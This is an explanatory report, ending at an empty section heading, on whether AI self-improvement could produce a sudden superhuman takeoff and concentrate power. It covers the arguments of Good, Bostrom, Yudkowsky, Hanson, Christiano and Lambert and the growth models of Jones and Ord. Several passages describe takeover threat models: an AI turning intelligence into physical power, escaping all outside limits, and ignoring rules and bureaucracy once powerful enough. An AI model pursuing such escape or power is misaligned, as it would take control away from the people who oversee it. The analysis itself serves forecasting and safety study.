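# Could superhuman AI emerge suddenly, and would it concentrate economic and strategic power?

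## What the hypothesis claims and the terms it uses

The fast-takeoff hypothesis is that AI could go from roughly human-level to far beyond human ability across most cognitive work within months, or a year or two at most. The usual argument is that designing AI is itself cognitive work, so better AI would speed up the development of even better AI. Many people who hold this view also think the first company or country to get there could gain a lasting economic or military lead. The statistician I. J. Good published the classic version of the argument in 1965. The philosopher David Thorstad lists the philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Stuart Russell among its later defenders.

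The hypothesis contains three claims, and one can be true even if another is false. The speed claim is that AI capability rises very fast. The concentration claim is that only a few companies or states hold this increased capability. The power claim is that they can turn it into wealth or force that nobody else can restrain.

The economist Robin Hanson, for instance, thinks machine intelligence could make the economy double in a matter of months but doubts that any single project would outpace the rest of the world, according to Matthew Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020). Gradual progress has also concentrated power before. Barnett's earlier post, *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019), gives the example of the western European states that conquered much of the world with industrial technology, including rifles that got slightly better each decade. And a company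 could be the only one with a fast-improving AI yet gain little power from it, if the AI were very good at tuning algorithms but mediocre at everything else. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models a case of this kind, in which AI research accelerates but economic output does not.

Still, speed affects how much a lead matters, as Ajeya Cotra argues in *Not all short timelines are created equal*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. If a six-month lead in AI turns into a lead of centuries in weapons technology, the leader probably has what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, enough for complete world domination. A six-month lead matters very little if AI only makes research and development modestly faster.

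### Speed and discontinuity

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, and authors disagree widely about how short it has to be to count as fast. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom reserved "fast" for minutes, hours or days, and called a takeoff of months or years "moderate". This report uses "fast" for a takeoff of months or at most a year or two, which is moderate by his standard. The AI researcher Paul Christiano instead calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. In 2008, Hanson estimated that the world economy doubled about every 15 years, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would bring faster growth than the world economy has ever seen. The post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* criticizes the term for this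 reason and proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

Cotra prefers to measure the pace of change by how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human rate, happen in each calendar year. In the fast view she describes, software improves itself to vastly superhuman levels within months, while factories and laboratories change little. Centuries' worth of technology then arrives in months, weeks or days. In the slow view, the self-improvement loop also needs robots and chip factories that run themselves, so the same transformation takes years and people see it coming.

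None of these definitions requires a break in the trend. Such a break is called a discontinuity, which Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts defines as an advance substantially above what one would expect from past progress. She measures its size by how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate of progress.

Two imaginary capability scores show the difference between fast growth and a discontinuity. The first starts at 1 and doubles every three months, reaching 16 after one year and 256 after two. Extending the trend from the first six months would have predicted this, so the growth is fast but has no discontinuity. The second score grows by 10% a year until one new model raises it by 61% overnight. That jump is a discontinuity because it delivers five years of progress at once (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61), but it is far smaller than the first score's 256-fold growth over two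 years.

The smooth curve also allows a large lead. If scores double every three months, a rival six months behind has a quarter of the leader's score. If they double every four years, a rival six months behind is only 8% below the leader's score.

Barnett gives generative adversarial networks, an early kind of image generator, as a milder example from real technology. In 2014 these networks produced poor black-and-white faces, and by late 2018 they produced nearly photorealistic ones, although each paper improved only a little on the one before. He also admits that whether a speed-up counts as a discontinuity under this definition depends on which past period one extrapolates from. For example, someone who extrapolated from the technological progress of 1700 to 1800 would have badly underestimated progress over the following century.

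### Good's argument and its missing step

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, needed only a few sentences for the argument:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is far better than any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
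4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. No one did, but the argument does not depend on the date.

An intelligence explosion requires each improvement to make the next one at least as easy, which Good assumes but never argues for. Being able to design a slightly better machine is not enough. The definition of an ultraintelligent machine doesn't guarantee that this condition holds, because the design work may get harder as the machines get better at it.

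Chalmers (2010) rebuilt the argument premise by premise in *The Singularity* and named its missing step the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He called it the most crucial assumption in the argument and saw several ways it could fail. Intelligence might have a ceiling, more intelligent systems might not be better designers, or returns might diminish, so that a 10% gain in one generation yields 5% in the next, then 2.5%, and so on.

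With those numbers, the endless series adds up to a gain of about 21%. If every generation instead gains the full 10%, the 49th is more than a hundred times as capable as the starting point. Chalmers replies to the worry about ceilings that the thesis only has to hold for some class of AI, and only for long enough to get far past people. This is a fair reply, but it leaves open whether any such class exists, and reasoning about the word "intelligence" can't settle that.

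Good's argument also doesn't specify how long the process would take. Forty-nine generations take less than a year if each needs a week, and about 25 years if each needs six months. Chalmers claimed only that the step to far-beyond-human AI would come within decades, though he thought "within years" was not unreasonable. To argue for speed, he added the premise that the AI would run on hardware much faster than the brain.

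Chalmers distinguishes this from a "speed explosion", an idea from the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and AIs as good as human designers take over. After two years their speed doubles, so they do the next two years' worth of work in one year, the next in six months, and so on, with speed approaching infinity four years after the start. Growth that reaches infinity at a finite date is called singular growth. Physics limits how fast any computer can run, so actual speeds could not become infinite, but Chalmers thought it unlikely that human brains were anywhere near those limits.

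### What AI researchers do all day

The difficulty of the next improvement depends on the work it requires. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. To make one, a company collects an enormous amount of text and other data and builds a neural network with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During pretraining, thousands of chips adjust the parameters until the network predicts the next piece of text well. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the behavior that led to success. This works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Staff then test the model and release it.

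The chips have three uses. Training compute goes into the final model. Experimental compute goes into testing ideas, often on small models that are never released. Inference compute runs finished models, both for customers and for the company's own researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 on final training runs, and the other 90% on experiments. Even if an AI replaced every researcher, it would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

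Much of this research aims to get more capability out of the same chips. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so a method that needs half the compute doubles efficiency. By one simple measure from Cunningham and colleagues, the training needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026.

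*When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, divides AI development into engineering and research. Engineers write code, set up infrastructure and oversee training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and work out what to try next. In practice the two overlap. For example, someone suspects that a change to the learning algorithm will save compute. They write the code, train two small models, one with the change and one without, fix a run that crashed, compare the results, and repeat the test at a larger size to see whether the gain holds. If it does, the change goes into the next big model.

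The work also varies in how much of the problem someone else has already defined. Anthropic's examples range from repairing a broken export button, to finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, to deciding what a team should build next quarter. "Automating AI research" means that AI does all of these jobs, including the last, and it can happen by degrees. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes three milestones that Cotra proposed. At adequacy, AI could just barely keep the work going without any humans. At parity, removing the AIs would slow progress more than removing all the humans. At supremacy, removing the humans would speed up the work.

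### Superhuman at what?

"Superhuman" means better than the best people at a particular kind of work, and that kind has to be named. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, distinguishes a superhuman coder from a superhuman AI researcher. The coder can do any coding task that the best engineer at an AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. The superhuman AI researcher can do the best researcher's whole job, also much faster and more cheaply. *AI 2027* defines artificial superintelligence as AI that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

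AI has passed people in some of these areas but not in others. When Anthropic gave its models code that trains a small AI and asked them to make it run faster, the best model made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The speed-up depends on how slow the starting code was, as Anthropic points out, but the comparison with a person on the same task is still valid. In the same report, Anthropic found large gaps when Claude had to choose its own goals.

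This unevenness matters for Good's argument, which assumes a machine that is better at everything. Chalmers noticed that the argument works without general intelligence, as long as some ability, such as programming, helps to create systems with more of that same ability. But then other abilities, such as doing science or designing weapons, explode only to the extent that they improve along with programming. Runaway progress in AI research is therefore not enough for a takeoff, which covers most cognitive work.

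In December 2026 AI was strong enough to make the question pressing but still too uneven to settle it. The abilities that matter for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Months earlier METR had found that one model, Claude Mythos Preview, had a 50% success rate on tasks that take people at least 16 hours, as Anthropic noted in June. AI had also solved famous open problems in mathematics, and Claude wrote most of Anthropic's code. AI's judgement lagged behind these abilities. When METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported, and models did worse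 than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The same article says METR had found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Outsiders can't easily weigh the evidence for this because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### Recursive self-improvement and related terms

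The phrase "recursive self-improvement" causes confusion because people use it to mean different things. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised it in the 2000s, used it to mean a "seed AI" understanding and modifying itself. Today people mostly apply it to companies whose models help build the next model, but they disagree about how much help counts. In a research note, METR staff found that Elon Musk and Andrej Karpathy use the term for any feedback from AI to better AI, while Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential.

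Even one company can use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic saw signs of AI helping to speed up AI research and called this recursive self-improvement, which by that definition had already begun. A month later Anthropic reserved the term for an AI that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. It added that "we are not there yet", and such an AI might never be built.

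This report uses the term broadly to mean AI contributing, in any degree, to making better AI. It doesn't imply any particular speed. Self-sustaining acceleration, a term from Cunningham and colleagues, means progress that keeps speeding up while human labour, compute and other outside inputs stay fixed. If A is algorithmic efficiency, the condition is that its growth rate, (dA/dt)/A, rises as A rises.

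An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI research done by AI progresses many times faster than before. Other definitions are stricter. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, requires the increase to reach superintelligence, and Cunningham and colleagues require capabilities to reach infinity in finite time. Under the first definition, an explosion can stall, for instance if AI rapidly perfects one part of the training process and the other parts then limit progress.

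Full automation does not guarantee any of this. Suppose a lab with a fixed stock of chips hands all its research to AI. The first doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 12 months, and each doubling lets the AI do twice as much research per month. If every further doubling needs three times as much research as the one before, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows down. If every further doubling needs only one and a half times as much, the second takes 9 months and the third 6.75, and even an infinite series of doublings would take only four years in total.

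## Arguments from first principles for and against a sudden jump

Once AI does AI research, whether that research speeds up depends on how quickly the remaining improvements get harder. Most of the classic arguments were made before anyone could measure this, so they draw on evolution, economics and the history of technology. They can't settle the question, but they show what must be true for each side to be right. In 2021, two of the main opponents in this debate also told each other what they expected to see before takeoff, and events in the five years since have tested some of those expectations.

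### Yudkowsky's chain reaction

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) turned Good's argument into a question about returns. If an AI uses its thinking to improve itself, how much more thinking can it do as a result? Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in December 1942. Splitting a uranium atom releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. The average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to is called k. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out, and if k is above 1, the reaction grows until something stops it.

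Fermi's reactor had a neutron multiplication factor (k) of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. Growth was slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons are emitted late, and without them k would have been slightly below 1. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends on the length of each cycle as well as on the return. For AI, the cycle is the time it takes to produce the next generation. At the same return, an AI that can rewrite its own code in an hour would progress much faster than a lab that has to wait months for a training run.

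Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes. In a "fizzle", k is below 1, perhaps because each further step of improvement needs ten times as much computing. In "combustion", k is slightly above 1 and AI grows exponentially at a manageable rate, as the world economy does. In an "explosion", k is far above 1 and the cycles are short. He expects the explosion, which requires four things:

1. The AI finds large improvements that its human designers missed.
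2. It can use them on computers it already has or can rent, without waiting for new chip factories.
3. Each gain pays for further gains until the AI is far beyond people.
4. It can turn that intelligence into physical power, for example by designing molecular machines.

The third is the hardest to defend, because even five big gains don't show that a sixth will follow. Yudkowsky's own argument also leaves the timing open. He thought the climb to superintelligence might take anywhere from seconds to years.

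He did make one prediction that looks testable. A self-improving AI without outside help should either get stuck or improve explosively, with steady progress possible only in a narrow range between the two. Today's AI seems to have been in that range for several years, contributing more and more to its successors without an explosion. But people still direct the work, so this isn't the unaided AI he had in mind, and he explicitly allowed for a period in which human researchers would have to keep driving progress.

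### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky's main evidence that returns continue is human evolution. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and natural selection produced the difference in around five million years. The fossil record shows no sign that each improvement took ten times as long as the one before. He argues that if a process without foresight made steady gains under steady pressure, researchers who get smarter as they work should make accelerating gains.

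He supports this with an argument about energy. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same thinking on 19%. If more thinking brought little benefit, brains would shrink, because the body could use the saved energy elsewhere. Our ancestors' brains grew, so better algorithms must have made extra brain tissue more worthwhile. This is decent evidence against sharply diminishing returns up to human intelligence, but much weaker evidence about what happens above that level or how hard the same steps are for engineers.

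Some of the gap between humans and chimpanzees may also come from a one-time gain. People went to the Moon because billions of them could use language and writing to build on each other's discoveries, and a species can only start doing that once. Yudkowsky replies that humans may have barely crossed the threshold for sharing knowledge. A person can't copy a skill directly into someone else's head, whereas AIs could copy themselves along with everything they have learned.

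Paul Christiano countered in his 2018 essay on takeoff speeds that evolution never selected chimpanzees for doing science or building technology, so their uselessness at both is little evidence of how hard it would have been to make a slightly less capable human. AI developers do select for usefulness at every step, so they should first find the equivalent of a mediocre human, which would already be valuable. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* makes the same objection and adds that it is unclear how much of human success comes from individual intelligence.

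This reply only works if developers don't overlook simple changes. A commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* (2020) pointed out that such changes almost certainly existed, since humans evolved. Yudkowsky thinks AI developers might miss similar ones, and he is right that evolution found a fairly small change that brought many abilities at once. This shows that a jump is possible, but not how likely one is when thousands of researchers are looking for that kind of change.

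### Bostrom's ratio and the hardware overhang

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom put the problem into a formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance, or dI/dt = O/R

Optimization power (O) is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance (R) is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose the AI does all the work, so that O is proportional to its intelligence (I). If R stays constant, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same amount of time. If R rises in proportion to I, each doubling takes twice as long as the last. If R is inversely proportional to I, each doubling takes half as long as the last, and the formula gives infinite intelligence at a finite date.

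One of Bostrom's examples reaches infinity after 18 months, but he did not mean this literally. As MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* points out, he immediately adds that recalcitrance could not stay constant near the physical limits of computing. The formula is also true by definition, since recalcitrance is whatever makes the two sides match, so the argument depends entirely on Bostrom's claims about O and R.

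Bostrom expects O to rise in two stages. First, human-level AI attracts money and researchers. Then the project reaches "crossover", after which most of the improvement comes from the AI's own work. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, breaks the argument into ten steps and locates the weak spot just before crossover, where Bostrom has to assume either that progress is already explosive or that crossover is close. In the guide's example of how far away crossover could be, Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use. If Google's staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, they save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement arrives only 1.0005 times as fast. The feedback stays small until a tool takes over a large share of its makers' work.

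Bostrom's reasons for expecting R to be low are more specific. One key insight might be missing while everything else is ready. An AI that suddenly became able to understand text could quickly learn an enormous amount by reading the whole internet. And a project could buy many times more hardware. This last possibility is often called a hardware overhang, which means the world has far more computing power than current software can use well. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips when someone discovers a program that does a researcher's job on 100 of them. The company could run 1,000 copies of the program that same day.

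But if more hardware helps and is cheap, developers should already be using a lot of it before they reach human level, so it is unclear why all that computing power would be sitting idle. AI Impacts adds that easy copying is not unique to AI. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers at once, but it replaces audio players that were only slightly worse. The thousand new researchers would be a jump only if the software they replaced on those chips was much less useful, and in that case the insight behind the new software would have caused the jump.

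Language models have mostly developed as the critics expected. They had to read much of the internet to become capable, so that knowledge wasn't left for a human-level AI to absorb all at once. AI companies also buy chips as fast as they can. A weaker version of the argument still holds, though. Reasoning models, which use extra computing to work through a problem before they answer, made existing chips more valuable from about 2024 on. And if a new model became good enough at research, a company could move chips from serving customers to running AI researchers.

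### Hanson's many small pieces

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated these questions in a series of blog posts in late 2008 and again in person in 2011. Hanson argued against a sudden local jump because he thought capability consists of many separate pieces of knowledge and skill. In his view, no single piece improves the whole very much, and firms buy, copy or leak the pieces. He concluded that one project couldn't get far ahead of everyone else, even if the world economy grew very fast.

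An essay on the website Reducing Suffering expresses a similar intuition that a mind, like an economy, consists of many parts interacting in complicated ways, so even a huge breakthrough in one part changes only a small part of the whole. The essay treats flight and nuclear weapons as different because they rested on a few fairly simple physical principles.

Hanson's argument relies heavily on the spread of knowledge. Yudkowsky accepted that this spread explains why the most advanced country doesn't keep pulling further ahead. In 2013 he noted that China was growing at about 8% a year and Australia at about 3%, because China could import what others had already discovered. But chimpanzees couldn't import human genes, and they fell further behind. AI could resemble either case, depending on how easily one project's improvements work in another's systems. Yudkowsky conceded that chess programs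 had progressed faster once their developers shared code, which moved him some way toward Hanson's view.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what a model can leave out. Hanson had calculated economic growth for a world of simulated human brains, which excludes minds larger or better designed than ours. Yudkowsky argued that every missing factor would make growth faster, so the estimate must be too low. Hanson answered that all useful models leave out important factors, and that leaving something out doesn't mean thinking it is negligible.

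Neither Hanson's nor Yudkowsky's picture of the AI industry has held up completely. The same general method, training a large network on huge amounts of data, now works for tasks as different as translation, programming and mathematics, which fits badly with Hanson's view of AI as separate pieces. But several companies reached similar abilities within months of each other, through a long series of improvements and enormous spending. Yudkowsky's sketch of an "extremely local takeoff" had a small number of leading projects keeping most of their research secret, which has largely come true. The most important part of the sketch was that a project would turn a lead of a few days or weeks into an unbridgeable one, and no project has done so yet.

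### Christiano's slightly worse AI

Christiano's 2018 essay starts from two premises. Before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, and that one would have almost as large an effect on the world. If both are true, the economy should be changing dramatically before superhuman AI arrives. This reasoning underlies his four-year-doubling test for a slow takeoff. Doubling world output in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with 3 or 4% in recent decades.

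The first premise is hard to deny, but Yudkowsky disputed the second. An hour before Fermi's reactor became self-sustaining, it was nearly self-sustaining but almost useless. Reactors with k (the average number of further fissions each fission causes) of 0.999 and 1.001 have almost the same design but very different outputs. Yudkowsky argued that an AI's predecessor could likewise have 95% of its technology but less than 10% of its impact.

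Christiano accepted that nuclear weapons were a jump, but thought the arguments for a jump in AI were much weaker. He thought that if one system could improve itself explosively in a day, an earlier system could have done it in a month and would have got there first. After AI doubled the speed of the whole field, the speed might double again in six months, then again in three. Progress would become extremely fast, but there would be warning beforehand.

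Both arguments depend on how crowded the field is. If many well-funded teams are working on every promising path, someone will probably build each intermediate version. Yudkowsky's counterexample was AlphaGo, DeepMind's program that beat the world's top Go players, because no other team of that size was building anything like it. Christiano replied that this kind of jump happens when a large laboratory enters a field where only individual programmers had been working, and that AI in general would be far too valuable to stay neglected. He was not certain, though, and once gave about a 30% chance that world output would double in one year without first doubling over four years.

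His test also has a problem, because output can lag far behind technology. Yudkowsky pointed out that designing a vaccine can take a day while getting permission to sell it takes much longer. He expected rules and bureaucracy to keep growth ordinary until an AI was powerful enough to ignore them. A slump can also distort the result. Kokotajlo looked for historical precedents and found that world output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but not in the 1,200 years before. He didn't count this as a precedent, because output had fallen between 1100 and 1300 and had doubled before that fall.

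### Lambert's lossy self-improvement

The newest of these arguments comes from the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who accepts that AI already helps to build AI. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he says that a runaway would require models to be able to keep improving themselves, each round to produce bigger gains than the last, and the loop not to lose efficiency. He thinks friction will undermine all three conditions, and that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

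He sees three sources of friction. First, AI is good at improving a single score, but a leading model has to do well on many measures at once, and the best researchers are those who can make many ideas work together. He estimates that the last 1 to 3% of performance accounts for over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training. Second, each extra AI agent adds less than the one before. One researcher can make good use of three or four, and some people can manage 30 or 40, but hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Third, people will still argue over which projects get billions of dollars' worth of computing.

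For the second friction Lambert uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If n workers can share a fraction p of a job, and the rest has to happen one step at a time, the job goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

If 90% of a job can be split among agents working in parallel, ten agents make the job about 5.3 times as fast and a thousand make it 9.9 times as fast, but no number of agents can make it more than 10 times as fast.

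The law holds only while p stays fixed, and that assumption is the part of the argument most open to attack. If AI learns to choose its own tasks well and the remaining fraction falls from 10% to 1%, the ceiling rises from 10 to 100. Friction also doesn't necessarily stop the loop from running away. Fermi's reactor constantly lost neutrons and still became self-sustaining because enough remained. Lambert would need to show that the losses bring k below 1. His examples are plausible, but they don't measure that.

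Events have partly supported Lambert. He doubted that models would soon make the more novel kind of discovery, but AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics. A reader had replied to his post that mathematics would supply almost unlimited training data and that the best mathematician in 2027 would be an AI. However, computers can check proofs, so proving theorems is close to the single-score work Lambert already expected AI to do well. His doubts about models' judgement look better supported, because models failed to design useful new tests for METR.

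### What Yudkowsky and Christiano expected in 2021

In September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote a hostile commentary on Christiano's essay, and the two then argued in an online chat. Christiano kept asking for predictions they could bet on. Yudkowsky found these difficult to offer because his most confident views were about what happens after AI passes a critical threshold.

Christiano expected bad coding assistants, then slightly less bad ones, and a very significant speed-up of programming well before the end. This has happened, as Claude's share of Anthropic's code shows. The possible doubling of Anthropic's pace of progress resembles the milestone he described, though he meant the whole field rather than one company. His revenue guess was much too low. He imagined Codex earning less than $10 million a year at first and then doubling annually, which gives at most $320 million after five years, but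 coding assistants now bring in billions. Yudkowsky had said that neither five years of stagnation nor a massive leap within two years would surprise him very much, so almost any outcome would have fit his view.

Investment is a clearer test. Christiano predicted that research spending on AI, and probably revenue too, would reach trillions of dollars before takeoff. Yudkowsky replied that his model pretty much ruled this out, although he later allowed that the first powerful AI might be built during a gold rush. AI companies now invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, which is less than Christiano's figure but much closer to the world he described. His prediction about Nvidia was less accurate. He expected competitors to wear down its lead in AI chips, but it has kept its lead and its very high profits, so one company can stay far ahead for years even in a rich and crowded industry.

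The main disagreement is still untested. World output has not begun the four-year doubling that Christiano expects, and no AI has made the sudden escape from all outside limits that Yudkowsky expects. Slow economic growth so far is compatible with both views, but it makes it harder for a four-year doubling to come before a one-year doubling, as Christiano's test requires. If world output doubled in a single year within the next two years, there would almost certainly have been no earlier four-year doubling, even if AI itself had improved smoothly.

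Christiano later argued that the growth of the AI industry is already evidence for the slow view. Suppose that, on the fast view, AI's yearly revenue before takeoff could be anywhere between $10 million and $10 trillion, with equal probability for each of the six factors of ten in that range. By the time revenue reaches $1 billion, two of the six have passed without a takeoff, and the odds should shift toward the slow view by a factor of 1.5. At $10 billion the factor is 2, and at $100 billion it is 3.

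A critic objected that believing in a fast takeoff doesn't commit anyone to a forecast about earlier, weaker AI products, just as you can't use conservation of energy to predict how quickly a radioactive element decays. This is a fair objection to the exact numbers, since Christiano chose the range himself. But Yudkowsky had said that revenue and research spending in the trillions before takeoff didn't fit his model, so the industry's growth is some evidence against his version of the fast view, though not against a version in which a huge AI industry comes before the fast takeoff.

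## Mathematical models of AI that improves AI

Nobody can test Bostrom's ratio, because nobody can measure recalcitrance on its own. Economists have models of research whose terms they can at least estimate, and over the past decade they and others have adapted these models to AI. The simplest version is a single equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and k is a constant that sets the time scale. The growth exponent, r, determines how much a better AI speeds up further improvement. At r = 1, doubling A doubles the speed, and growth is exponential. At r = 2, doubling A makes improvement four times as fast, and at r = 0.5 only about 1.4 times as fast.

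It follows that each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first takes 12 months. Ten doublings raise efficiency about a thousandfold, and the time they take depends heavily on r:

| Growth exponent r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13.8 months | 41.8 months | about 242 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 120 months |
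| 1.2 | 10.4 months | 3.4 months | about 70 months |

At r = 1.2, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into about 93 months, so growth is singular. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that people who use these models expect the equation to stop fitting before then, but think it could fit well for much of the growth.

The exponent and the length of the first doubling both matter, because all these times scale with the first doubling. If it took one month instead of 12, efficiency would rise a thousandfold in about 20 months even at r = 0.8, where each doubling takes longer than the last.

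### Where the growth exponent comes from

Most of these models build on an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Jones used A for the technology of the whole economy. L is the number of researchers and δ is each researcher's productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for duplication, since teams working at the same time often do some of the same work. The exponent β is above 0 and accounts for ideas getting harder to find, since people tend to make the easy discoveries first.

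If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, and every doubling of A cuts its percentage growth rate by about 24%. With a fixed number of human researchers, growth therefore keeps slowing. Jones explained the steady growth of the past by arguing that better technology had supported a growing population, which supplied more and more researchers.

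AI changes this because better algorithms supply researchers directly. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The amount of AI labour is then the compute available for research (C) times efficiency, or L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If compute stays fixed, δC^λ is a constant and the equation reduces to the first one, with r = 1 + λ − β. So r is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but it also makes the remaining ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the growth rate rises by about 15% with each doubling, as in the r = 1.2 row of the table. If the two values are swapped, it falls by about 13%, as in the r = 0.8 row.

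The ratio λ/β is the return to research, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. It crosses 1 at the same point as r but otherwise differs from it. In the example, r is 1.2 and the return to research is 1.5. Cunningham and colleagues derive such thresholds for several models. Measuring the returns is a separate and difficult problem.

Ord calls the result a "labour explosion", because the model produces ever more AI researchers but no smarter ones. He treats it as a rough lower bound, since AIs could also work on making themselves more intelligent. This is reasonable if a huge number of equally good researchers can all find useful work, which is one of the model's weaker assumptions.

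### Ord's test for infinite growth

In the standard equation, any growth faster than exponential is also singular. Ord shows that this comes from the choice of a power of A and isn't true in general. He replaces kA^r with any function f(A), so that dA/dt = f(A). A small gain dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), and adding up these times gives the date at which A reaches infinity:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from the starting level A₀ to infinity

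If f(A) is always positive and this integral is finite, growth is singular. For f(A) = A², starting from A = 1, the integral equals 1, so A reaches infinity after one unit of time. For f(A) = A, the integral is infinite, so A grows exponentially but remains finite at all times.

When f(A) = A log A, the percentage growth rate is log A, which keeps rising, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. But the integral is still infinite, so A never reaches infinity at a finite date. The solution is A(t) = A₀^(e^t), and an AI that starts at 2 reaches about 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. This could happen if each AI researcher's contribution grew with the logarithm of the total number of researchers, because they learned a little from one another. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had preferred the same formula because it avoids infinity. Only a narrow range of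 conditions produces this growth, though, and Ord admits that even slight duplication of work or slightly harder ideas could push growth out of that range.

Ord's more important point is that AI improves in steps. Someone has to design a new system, train it and put it to work before it can help with the next one. He compares this to a microphone 30 metres from a loudspeaker. The feedback gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to travel back to the microphone. For AI, each step could take months.

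The equation then becomes A(n+1) = A(n) + f(A(n)), where n counts the generations. With f(A) = A² and a starting level of 1, the next five generations score 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. If each generation takes one unit of time, the continuous equation reaches infinity by the time the stepwise score reaches 2. The stepwise score grows very fast but remains finite after any finite number of steps.

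Singular growth therefore requires infinitely many generations in a finite time. Ord proves that it happens exactly when the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity. If the nth generation takes 12/n months (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on), the total time grows without limit, so there is no singularity, however large the gains are. In Solomonoff's speed explosion, by contrast, each step takes half as long as the last, so the total time is finite, and even adding one point to A per generation would produce a singularity.

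Generation times can't realistically shrink to zero. An AI can rewrite the software tools around a fixed model in seconds, but those gains soon run out if the model itself doesn't change. Better pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades. If generation time has a floor and each generation is better by the same percentage, Ord expects growth to go through four phases:

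1. Human researchers drive exponential growth at the current pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and generations get shorter, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. Generation time reaches its floor, and growth is exponential again but much faster than before.
4. The remaining improvements run out and A levels off.

None of this rules out a fast takeoff. Ord says that if AI made progress ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of human-speed progress, even if the curve kept its old shape. The minimum time per generation is a more practical constraint than the lack of a point at which progress becomes infinite. If every generation takes three months, each of the four generations in a year must be about 5.6 times as efficient as the last for efficiency to rise a thousandfold. Gains that large would also give people very little chance to learn from one model's problems before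 the next model arrived. Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times.

### Simulating fully automated AI research

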